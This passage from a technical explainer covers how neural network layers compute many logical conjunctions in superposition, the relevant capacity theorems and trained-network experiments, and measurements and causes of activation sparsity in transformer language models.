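The method extends to larger conjunctions. For the AND of n features, the bias becomes −(n − 1) and the subsets become larger, so that enough of them contain all n features. Weighted sums of such readouts give other logical functions. Exclusive-or, which no single neuron can compute, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

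### What the theorems guarantee

Hänni and colleagues prove several versions of the result for different kinds of input. The widths in the table omit constant factors, and all but the first also omit logarithmic factors. Except in the last row, s is fixed while m grows.

| Result | Input and weights | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | a separate input for each feature, designed weights | 1 | log⁸m/ε² |
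| Theorem 2 | features in superposition, designed weights | 1 | √m/ε² |
| Theorem 3 | a separate input for each feature, random weights, no bias | 1 | 1/ε² |
| Theorem 8 | a logic circuit m gates wide and L layers deep, features in superposition | 2L | m^(2/3) s² |

Theorem 1 describes the construction above. In Theorem 2, the input features are in superposition. The dot product of the input with a feature's direction approximately recovers that feature, and the layer's weights can include this step. The biases remain −1, but the recovery errors increase the required width.

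The paper's abstract gives a width of order m^(2/3) for the one-layer task with superposed inputs, while Theorem 2 gives √m for the same task. The two are consistent because √m is smaller than m^(2/3), so the abstract makes a weaker claim than the theorem. In the body of the paper, the exponent 2/3 appears in Theorem 8, which is about deep networks. The main text sketches the proof of Theorem 2 but omits the error calculation that leads to √m.

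Deep networks need the greater width because errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer. The construction in Theorem 8 alternates AND layers with layers that correct errors. A correction layer writes each feature to a random set of neurons and rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number. A difference of two ReLUs that approximates a step can do the rounding, such as 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which removes errors of up to 1/3 around 0 and 1.

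The exponent comes from the errors that reach each neuron before rounding. For fixed s, a neuron in the correction layer takes input from about m/√d features, each with an error of about 1/√d and a random sign. The sum of such errors grows with the square root of their number, so the total is about √(m/d^1.5). This stays below the rounding limit only if m is less than about d^1.5, so d must exceed about m^(2/3).

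Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that language models correct errors too. In GPT-2 small, changes to an activation vector hardly affect the output until they reach a certain size. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent perturbation experiments that suggest large language models correct errors for specific features.

The theorems describe what happens as m grows without limit, and the practical savings may be small. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, while one neuron per pair would take 500 billion. If the omitted constant were 1, the formula in Theorem 1 would exceed even 500 billion for an error of 0.2. The survey also notes that the proof of Theorem 8 is a sketch with draft supporting material, and that none of the theorems guarantees that training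 finds such weights.

### Conjunctions without biases

Theorem 3 replaces the designed weights with random ones from a normal distribution centred on zero and sets every bias to zero. The ANDs of all pairs are still available to within ε. An example with four neurons illustrates this, one for each way of assigning weights of 1 or −1 to the two features of a pair.

| Weights | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both | Sign in the readout |
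|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | + |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | − |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |

The readout adds the activations of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts those of the other neurons and halves the result. This computes AND exactly, giving 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. With random weights, the same rule works on average. If only one feature is present, it affects the added and subtracted neurons equally, so its effect cancels out. If both are present, their contributions reinforce each other in some of the added neurons and partly cancel in the subtracted ones, which leaves a positive difference. Any other features present add noise, which averages out with more neurons.

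This four-neuron group also solves the single AND neuron's problem with strong features. When the feature strengths x₁ and x₂ are both zero or more, the readout equals the smaller of the two, so one feature alone gives 0 however strong it is.

Theorem 3 therefore shows that a layer can compute conjunctions without learned biases. ReLU is nonlinear at zero even without a bias, and weights of both signs place different inputs on different sides of zero. The weights need both signs because, if a neuron has no bias and all its weights and inputs are zero or positive, it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no combination of such neurons can compute an AND.

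A negative bias is still useful for making individual neurons selective. In the subset construction with p = 0.05 and five features present, a neuron fires on about 2% of inputs, because it fires only when at least two of its features are present. A neuron with random weights and no bias fires on about half of all inputs, so its activation alone is almost no evidence for any particular pair. Both layers make the same conjunctions available, but only the layer with negative biases has sparse activations.

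### How many conjunctions a layer can hold

Universal-AND requires the AND of every pair of features, but a real network needs particular conjunctions that depend on what it has learned. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies this version of the task, in which a network receives features in superposition and must output a chosen list of m′ ANDs, also in superposition and in a chosen order.

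A counting argument gives a lower bound on the network's width, d. There are m′! ways to order the m′ outputs, so the weights must carry about m′ log m′ bits to specify one ordering. A fixed number of d × d weight matrices with a few bits per weight can hold only about d² bits. The width must therefore be at least of order √(m′ log m′), whatever the activation function, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d chosen features. The bound still holds, with a different constant, if the network may be wrong on some inputs.

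Their own construction comes close to this limit, with a width of order √m′ · log m′ and a constant number of layers. It is exact when at most two features are present, and chaining such networks does not accumulate errors. Storing which of m′ features are present takes a width of only order log m′, so a layer can represent exponentially more features than it can compute.

Theorem 2 seems to contradict this lower bound. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the bound would require a width of at least order m, but the theorem needs only about √m. Adler and Shavit attribute the advantage of an earlier version of the construction to its simpler setting, in which only the neurons are in superposition and each input and output has its own place. Shi and colleagues point to a difference between the tasks. Computing every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify which conjunctions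 to compute. The survey rejects another possible explanation, that one result is exact and the other approximate, because any readout with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after rounding.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count a different resource, the number of dimensions in the vector that stores the features. They store m features in one vector, each as a random direction, and give every pair its own threshold unit, which reads the vector along the sum of the pair's two directions. Without interference, the reading would be 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are present. The table gives the number of dimensions needed for the units to be correct when s features are present, with natural logarithms, in the limit where log s is negligible compared with log m.

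| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16 s log m | 4 s log m |
| The probability that every output is correct tends to one | 8 s log m | 2 s log m |

Because inputs are sparse, the best threshold is above the midpoint between 1 and 2, and it approaches 2 as inputs become sparser. Far more pairs have one feature present than two, so interference has far more chances to push a sum of 1 above the threshold than to push a sum of 2 below it. Keeping the expected number of errors low is a different requirement from avoiding errors in nearly all cases, because the units share their inputs. If interference badly distorts one feature, many pairs that include it fail together, so a few such cases can raise the expected number of errors even when nearly all others have none.

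The fourfold saving appears only slowly as m grows. For a million features with ten present, the fuller formulas by Li and colleagues give about 2,600 and 2,200 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5, and about 1,500 and 1,400 with the best threshold, so choosing the bias well saves about 40% of the dimensions. These figures exclude the units themselves, one for each of the 500 billion pairs.

### Dense circuits in trained networks

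These constructions do not show what gradient descent finds. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on Universal-AND. A typical network had 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, with three features present at a time. Each feature had its own input, and a trained linear layer read out the ANDs. The networks learned the task, and those with more neurons made smaller errors.

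Unlike in the subset construction, each neuron had a substantial weight on every feature. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of features, the readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights are equal and subtracts those of the neurons whose weights differ, much as in Theorem 3. Newgas's explanation uses a bias of 0.05 and reproduces AND exactly if other features don't interfere. When Newgas froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

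Even networks with 5,000 or 10,000 neurons, enough for one per pair, learned the dense solution. Newgas suggests this is because every neuron contributes to every readout, so each average covers more neurons, and because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small weights over a few large ones. The variance of the readout, by an approximate calculation, is of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d log²m) for the subset construction, so the dense circuit is better if inputs are sparse enough. With ten or more features present, the networks began to learn poorer solutions, such as a readout of about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), particularly when they had no more neurons than features.

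These experiments provide little evidence about which circuit prevails in large networks. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula log²m/√d gives a connection probability of about 0.67, so even the sparse circuit would connect each neuron to most of the features. The two circuits differ clearly only in much wider layers.

### Sparse codes in trained networks

Training can also find sparse arrangements. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a task in which 50 ReLU neurons must compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 features. The task involves no conjunctions but, like computing many conjunctions, it requires more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. Their network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, a later analysis by Bhagat and colleagues linked this advantage to a side effect of the design,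 the mixing of a little of the other features into each target, and found that the advantage disappeared without it.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. When they trained with the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 features about equally well. Ignoring half the features would have given a loss about 28 times as high.

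In this network, each feature has large positive weights on five to seven neurons, which form its code, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one feature on another feature's code neurons, the largest output was the second feature for every pair they tested. The network has no biases. Instead, each feature has weights of about −0.02 on the neurons outside its code, so a positive feature by itself leaves them at zero.

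They see a resemblance to the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues but call the match only suggestive, because the task uses continuous values rather than logical functions. The survey adds that the outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The choice of loss clearly affects whether neurons share features in this task, although networks trained on Universal-AND with a weighted squared error also shared them.

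### Feature channels for chosen conjunctions

The learned codes are easiest to see when a network needs to compute ANDs for only some pairs of inputs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU neurons to report whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to one AND. They found that the two inputs of an AND had positive weights on the same set of neurons. They call this set a feature channel because each neuron in it receives both inputs and computes their conjunction.

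For example, x₃ and x₁₁ belonged to the same AND and shared neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also served three other ANDs, including "x₀ and x₄". It therefore responds similarly to x₃ with x₁₁, which form an AND, and to x₃ with x₄, which do not. The output neuron can distinguish the two pairs because x₃ and x₁₁ share six neurons, whereas x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4.

Other neurons provide evidence against a conjunction. Neuron 3 has a negative weight on the output and positive weights on both x₃ and x₄, so it helps cancel the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and nearly offset each other when both inputs are present, so it hardly affects the true conjunction.

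ANDs shared neurons even though there were twice as many neurons as ANDs, so a lack of space cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to end in a solution with overlapping codes because many more of these exist than solutions with separate codes, but they have not proved this.

The channels are visible in the weights alone. For each input, Adler and colleagues looked for the other input whose weights across the hidden neurons were most similar in absolute value. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this method almost always recovered all the pairs.

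Adler and colleagues also examined biases and capacity in networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, using ANDs of four features. With few ANDs, nearly all the neurons with positive output weights had negative biases, as threshold detectors should. Beyond about 15 to 20 ANDs, more and more of these neurons had positive biases. In the two larger networks this began before accuracy fell, and they conclude that a negative bias is "helpful, but not crucial". Training errors appeared once there were about as many ANDs as hidden neurons. These networks did not approach the theoretical limit of about d²/log d, at least with this training method and these difficult examples, where inputs that made an AND false often met three of its four conditions.

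### Smooth and gated neurons

Neurons can share conjunctions without using ReLU. Hänni and colleagues' proof for random weights uses neurons that square their pre-activations. The square (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² contains the term 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, and x₁x₂ is the AND of the two features when each is 0 or 1. A readout that weights each neuron's output by w₁w₂ keeps this term and averages out the others. They argue that a similar strategy works for other nonlinear functions, which would include GELU and SiLU.

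Gated neurons produce such products directly. If the gate has weights g₁ and g₂ on two features and the up-projection has weights u₁ and u₂, a bilinear neuron computes (g₁x₁ + g₂x₂)(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), which contains the term (g₁u₂ + g₂u₁)x₁x₂. Summing the outputs of many neurons with random weights, each multiplied by its own g₁u₂ + g₂u₁, recovers the AND, although none of the neurons has a threshold. The subset construction is harder to adapt because it relies on neurons outputting zero, and the small negative outputs of smooth neurons would enter every average. Adler and Shavit's limit also applies to smooth and gated networks because it depends only on the number of bits in the weights.

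### A conjunction as a property of a group

An AND neuron for a single conjunction fires only when both features are present. A neuron in the subset construction fires only when at least two of the features it reads are present, but its activation does not show which ones. With 1,000 features and p = 0.05, it reads about 50 features, which form about 1,225 pairs. Detecting a particular conjunction therefore requires a weighted sum of activations along the direction that corresponds to it. This sum is close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise, but only if the input is sparse enough. In the earlier example, the input with features 1, 3, 4 and 5 gave a false reading of 1.

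That such a direction exists is also only weak evidence that the network uses the conjunction. A linear probe is a readout that a researcher fits to a network's activations to test whether they contain particular information. By Theorem 3, suitable readouts for the ANDs of all pairs exist even in an untrained random layer, if it is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers have found probes for the exclusive-or of arbitrary concepts in language models. The network uses a conjunction only if later weights read its direction, and Shi and colleagues conclude that showing this requires evidence about the model's downstream behaviour as well as a successful probe.

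## What activation sparsity means and how much of it there is

### Four properties called sparsity

The subset construction works only if each input has few features. The neurons in the construction output zero on most inputs. Researchers use "sparsity" for both of these properties and for two others. The table gives an example of each for a layer of 1,000 neurons that processes text that can contain any of 5,000 features.

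| Property | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 970 of the 1,000 neurons output zero for one token | one activation vector |
| Low firing rate | neuron 12 fires on 3 tokens in every 1,000 | one neuron over many inputs |
| Feature sparsity | one token has 20 of the 5,000 features | the input |
| Weight sparsity | neuron 12 has nonzero weights on 5 of its 768 inputs | the trained network |

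A network can have one of these properties without the others. In a layer with random weights and no biases, about half the neurons fire, no matter how few features are present. A neuron that reads only five inputs can still fire on every token if its bias is positive.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a language model whose weights are mostly zero. The neuron's pre-activation averages −2.0, rising as high as 3.9 on speech verbs such as "whispered" and falling as low as −7.2 on "is" and "are". The neuron uses GELU, which turns −2.0 into about −0.05, so its output is rarely exactly zero even though the model's weights are sparse.

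### Zeros per token and zeros per neuron

Activation sparsity and firing rates summarise the same matrix, which has a row for each token and a column for each neuron. Here is an example with four tokens and eight neurons.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
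| Third | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Firing rate | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

The layer is 75% sparse on every token, yet neuron 1 always fires and neurons 6 to 8 never do. The average firing rate is 25%. This always equals the average share of nonzero entries, because both are the number of nonzero entries in the matrix divided by the total number of entries.

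The average does not determine how the firing is distributed among the neurons. The layer would also be 75% sparse if neurons 1 and 2 always fired and the other six never did. The activation pattern would then be the same for every token and carry no information about the input. If each neuron instead fired on exactly one token, with two neurons firing per token, the sparsity would still be 75%, but the pattern would identify the token.

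### Measurements in T5 and a vision transformer

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured both quantities in trained transformers. Their main language model was T5-Base, which has 24 MLP blocks with 3,072 ReLU neurons each. Before training, about 50% of the activations were nonzero, as expected with random weights. After training, the average over all layers was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per token. The individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, or from about 34 neurons to about 369. (The paper's abstract gives the average as 3.0%.)

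The training objective did not reward zero activations. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process produces them, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) attributes them to a drift in the weights.

Activations were also sparse in ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and processes them much like tokens. On average, 6.3% of its activations were nonzero, or about 194 of 3,072. The model normally uses GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so they could count exact zeros. This reduced accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58% on a task with about 21,000 image classes. In T5, sparsity was nearly the same on unseen text as on training text.

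Li and colleagues checked whether the low average came from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do. They recorded how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired on 409,600 tokens. A few fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of them. The rarest fired on about 0.001%, or roughly four tokens, so every neuron fired at least once. The other layers looked similar.

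Wider layers had a smaller share of active neurons but more active neurons in total. For example, if a layer grows from 3,072 neurons to 6,144 and the active share falls from 2.7% to 2%, the number of active neurons rises from 83 to 123. Explaining the layer's output for one token then requires examining more neurons. Deeper models also tended to be sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many middle layers had less than 1% nonzero activations, while every layer of the shallower versions had more than 1%.

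### The first layer and the last

Averages over a whole model hide large differences between layers. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 16 such sequences. For the neurons that fired in a sequence, they also calculated how often each one fired there. The last column gives the firing rate that the most active tenth of those neurons reached or exceeded.

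| Layer | Active on one token | Active in a sequence | Active in a batch | Firing rate of the busiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 6.9% |

The first and last layers have similar sparsity on a single token but differ in how much the active neurons overlap between tokens. Each token activates about 1,300 neurons in the first layer, and the whole batch activates only about 4,400, so the same neurons fire repeatedly. Many of them fire on nearly every token, like neuron 1 in the small matrix. In the last layer, each token activates about 1,000 neurons, but the batch activates about 31,000. Half of the neurons that fire at all in a sequence fire on only about three of its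 512 tokens.

Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer may encode information mostly in how strongly a shared set of neurons fires, while the last layers may encode it mainly in which neurons fire, as one would expect of threshold detectors for specific conjunctions. They present this as a hypothesis based only on firing statistics.

The contrast persisted when they changed the training settings. At all four learning rates they tried, the first layer used a smaller share of its neurons over a batch than any other layer, between 13% and 37%. In a 14-layer model, however, one of the middle layers also used very few of its neurons.

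The layers that are sparsest per token differ between models. In the T5 and ViT models, the first few and last few layers had more active neurons than the middle ones, whereas in Wild and Anderson's model the last two layers had the fewest. Wild and Anderson also found no clear effect of depth on the share of neurons active per token, but they agree with Li and colleagues that wider layers have a lower share.

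### Rarely firing neurons and dead ones

A neuron that never fires in a sample may be dead, meaning that no realistic input makes it fire, or it may detect something that the sample does not contain. The size of the sample matters. If a neuron fires on a share f of tokens, independently of one another, the probability that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN).

The rarest neuron in T5's first layer, which fires on 0.001% of tokens, would stay silent in about 92% of 8,192-token batches, so some of the neurons that Wild and Anderson counted as unused in a batch may fire rarely rather than be dead. If a neuron stays silent for 20 million tokens, its firing rate is probably below one in 7 million. This estimate is optimistic because real tokens are not independent. For example, a neuron that detects a legal phrase may fire often in a few documents and never elsewhere.

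Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law and other material through the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. These silent neurons were in the first half of the network, and practically every neuron in the second half fired at least once. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the silent neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. They also found neurons that fired only at the first few token positions of the input, whatever the text, so a neuron that is silent at almost every position isn't necessarily dead.

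Testing neurons on different kinds of text helps to show whether inactive ones are dead or just specialised. *Aurora* (2026) reports many dead neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, an openly available language model, but fewer than 0.1% per layer after layer ten. Of the neurons that were dead on one dataset, 99.7% were dead on all the others, which included code, mathematics and ordinary prose. If the neurons were specialists, some should have become active when the subject changed. The test counted a neuron as dead if measures such as the size of its activations fell below chosen thresholds, so a "dead" neuron here has negligible activations, not necessarily zero ones.

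In discussions of training, "dead" instead describes a neuron that cannot recover. No gradient passes through a ReLU neuron that is off, so if a neuron is off for every training input, its weights receive no gradient. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls such a neuron inactive and uses "dead" only for one that stays inactive for all or nearly all of training. According to the paper, neurons are often inactive at some step but rarely for the whole of training. An inactive neuron can recover because earlier layers continue to change, which changes its inputs.

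Wild and Anderson observed many such recoveries. In the last layer of their model, 12.5% of the neurons did not fire in the first training batch, but nearly all of these became active later. In the first layer, by contrast, the share of active neurons fell from 97% in the first batch to 13% at the end.

After the early stages of training, however, the unused neurons no longer mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that did not fire in the current batch, about 30% of them, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was statistically unchanged, but performance collapsed when they silenced the same number of neurons at random. Starting with smaller layers did hurt performance. In another run, the first layer ended up using 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons. When Wild and Anderson trained a new model with only 7,455 neurons in that layer and reduced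 the other layers in the same way, the first layer used only 1,364 neurons and the model performed substantially worse.

### Recent models with squared ReLU

Some recent language models use squared ReLU, which outputs max(0, z)². It has the same threshold as ReLU, so neurons fire on the same inputs and researchers can again count exact zeros. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (*BitSparse*, 2026) counted them in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. On 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, 92.73% of its MLP activations were zero. The layers they list individually ranged from 86.5% to 97.2%.

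This percentage is lower than the 97.3% of zeros in T5-Base, but the models differ much more in their number of active neurons. Each MLP block in Nemotron-H-8B has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 fire on an average token, compared with about 83 in T5-Base.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked sparsity during the training of Modded-NanoGPT, a small transformer with 162 million parameters and 12 layers. About 50% of its activations were zero at the start, as in T5, and the share rose rapidly to about 82%. That left about 18% nonzero, several times the share in T5-Base. High sparsity is therefore common in trained ReLU transformers, but its level varies.

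The count of zeros may be too high because Zhu and colleagues measured the activations after squaring them, and a computer can round the square of a very small number to zero. In the 16-bit format they used, this can happen only to activations below about 10⁻¹⁹, so it probably adds few zeros.

Averages over long sequences also hide differences between tokens. In Nemotron-H-8B, the sequence with the fewest zeros had 91.76% zeros, less than one percentage point below the average, but each sequence's figure is an average over 4,096 tokens and 24 MLP blocks. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) counted the active neurons for each token in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* and found that the maximum was often orders of magnitude above the average.

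Cetin and colleagues made their models sparser than those above by adding a training penalty proportional to the average size of the activations. They used gated MLPs with ReLU as the gate function. A mild penalty produced more than 99% zeros, with a negligible effect on performance in their tests. The figures for T5 and Nemotron-H show how sparse models become without such a penalty.

### Models without exact zeros

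Almost no activations in a gated MLP with SiLU or GELU are exactly zero, so Szatkowski and colleagues measure sparsity by how many activations they can set to zero before the model's performance suffers. For each activation vector, their "top-p" rule keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total over all entries, and sets the rest to zero.

The absolute values of the entries in the vector (4, −2, 1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04) add up to 8. With p = 0.9, the absolute values of the entries kept must add up to at least 7.2. The three largest add up to only 7, so the rule keeps four entries and sets the other four to zero, which gives a sparsity of 50%. With p = 0.75, the target is 6, so two entries are enough and the sparsity is 75%.

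Szatkowski and colleagues apply the rule with the same p in every layer, test the model on nine sets of questions and other language tasks, and repeat this for different values of p. The model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. A model that originally scores 70% could score as low as 69.3% at its critical sparsity.

The table gives the critical sparsity of several models. Each column comes from a separate experiment that applied the rule to only one kind of vector. The intermediate vector is the product of the gate and the up-projection, and the input vector is what the MLP block receives.

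| Model | Neurons per layer | Intermediate | Gate | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% |

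Larger models usually tolerate more zeros, but Qwen2.5 32B has a lower critical sparsity than the 14B version for both the intermediate and the gate vector. The intermediate vector tolerates the most zeros in every row. One likely reason is that its entries are products, so an entry is small if either factor is close to zero.

Further training can change a model's critical sparsity even when the architecture stays the same. The version of Gemma 3 27B trained to follow instructions has a critical sparsity of 84.1% for the intermediate vector, ten percentage points higher than the original. For Qwen2.5 3B, the same kind of training lowered it from 71.2% to 59.8%.

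Critical sparsity also depends on the task. LLaDA-8B is a language model that fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Its critical sparsity for the intermediate vector ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Many recent large models also use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many separate MLPs and a token passes through only a few of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so the model does not compute the activations of the other 94%. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity within the experts was comparable to that of models without experts. Anyone reporting a sparsity figure for such a model therefore has to specify whether it includes the experts that a token skips.

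### Removable activations and zero activations

Critical sparsity describes how removing many neurons together affects average accuracy in a particular set of tests, when each removal may change the output a little. The share of zeros measures something different, because removing a ReLU neuron that is off for a token does not change the layer's output, whatever the task.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the model's computation changes. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may still choose that answer and get the same score. This matters in practice because a level of sparsity that is harmless on PIQA may reduce performance on WinoGrande.

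The top-p rule also ranks activations only by size, which can differ from their effect on the layer's output. An activation of 0.1 with a write vector of length 10 contributes as much to the output as an activation of 1 with a write vector of length 1, but the rule removes the smaller activation first.

Extreme values cause a related problem. Suppose one entry is 1,000 and a hundred others are 1. The total is 1,100, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps only the large entry and removes the rest, even if they carry most of the information about the token. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in a few layers, particularly in the gates of Gemma 3 27B, and attribute this to massive activations of this kind.

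The results for input vectors are perhaps the clearest evidence that an entry can be removable without being "off". An input vector has not yet passed through the MLP block's activation function, so its entries have no threshold and no off state. Yet the smaller models tolerate at least as many zeros in the input as in the gate. A high critical sparsity can therefore reflect redundancy or small contributions, even if the neurons don't behave like switches.

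Critical sparsity allows a rough comparison between ReLU models and models with smooth activation functions. With p = 1, the top-p rule removes only entries that are already zero, so a ReLU model's critical sparsity is at least its natural share of zeros on the same text. If Nemotron-H-8B has about as many zeros on the test questions as on ordinary text, its critical sparsity is at least about 93%, compared with 52% for the intermediate vector of Llama 3.1 8B. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that the Llama figure is also a lower bound, because a rule tailored to each layer might remove more.

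## Why training makes activations sparse

About half of a ReLU layer's activations are zero before training, when the weights are random. In trained transformers, the share is usually much higher, although the training objective does not reward zeros. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute.

### What a threshold alone explains

A pre-activation is a sum of many weighted inputs, so its values over a large body of text are often roughly normally distributed. The firing rate then depends only on how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average weighted sum.

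| Distance of the threshold above the average | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% |

If all the neurons in T5-Base were alike, the model's average of 2.7% would put each threshold about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

The normal curve poorly predicts the firing rates of neurons that respond to only a few rare features. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of two independent features, each present 5% of the time. Both are present, and the neuron fires, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average weighted sum, so the normal curve would give a rate of only 0.0003%.

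Real features are rarely independent. If one feature is present in 5% of inputs and a second is present in half of those, their conjunction is true for 2.5% of inputs. A polysemantic neuron that fires for ten unrelated conjunctions, each true for 0.25% of inputs, also fires on about 2.5% of them. Conjunction detectors should therefore fire rarely, but a low firing rate is only weak evidence that a neuron detects conjunctions, because a neuron with random weights and a high threshold fires just as rarely. The calculation also doesn't explain why training would raise thresholds or change weights in this way.

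### The first gradient steps

Li and colleagues prove that training initially pushes activations down. They consider a network that ends with a ReLU layer followed by a linear output layer. Let pᵢ be the pre-activation of neuron i and vᵢ its write vector. The network's output is f = Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ)vᵢ, and for a target y the squared error is ½‖f − y‖². If neuron j fires, the derivative of the error with respect to its pre-activation is

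(f − y)·vⱼ = pⱼ‖vⱼ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ max(0, pᵢ) vᵢ·vⱼ − y·vⱼ.

Before training, the write vectors are random, average to zero, and are unrelated to one another and to the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive on average because pⱼ is positive and a squared length cannot be negative. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it tends to lower pⱼ.

An untrained neuron that fires adds a random vector to the output, which usually increases the error. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. With this loss, a firing neuron raises the predicted probability of the answers its write vector favours, which shifts the average in the derivative towards positive values.

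The proof stops applying after the first update, because that update makes the write vectors depend on the targets. Suppose a network has only one active neuron, with p = 1 and write vector (1, 0), and the target is (3, 0). The derivative is 1 − 3 = −2, so gradient descent now raises the activation. The theorem also covers only the last ReLU layer, and it holds on average over random write vectors, not for every neuron.

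The push on a single input fades as the activation shrinks, so with small steps it never takes the neuron below its threshold on that input. But the neuron uses the same weights for every input. If it fires on token vector x with derivative g, a step of size η changes its read vector by −ηgx, which changes its pre-activation on another token vector x′ by −ηg(x·x′). When all token vectors share a large average component, x·x′ is mostly positive, so the step also lowers pre-activations on tokens where the neuron was barely firing or already silent.

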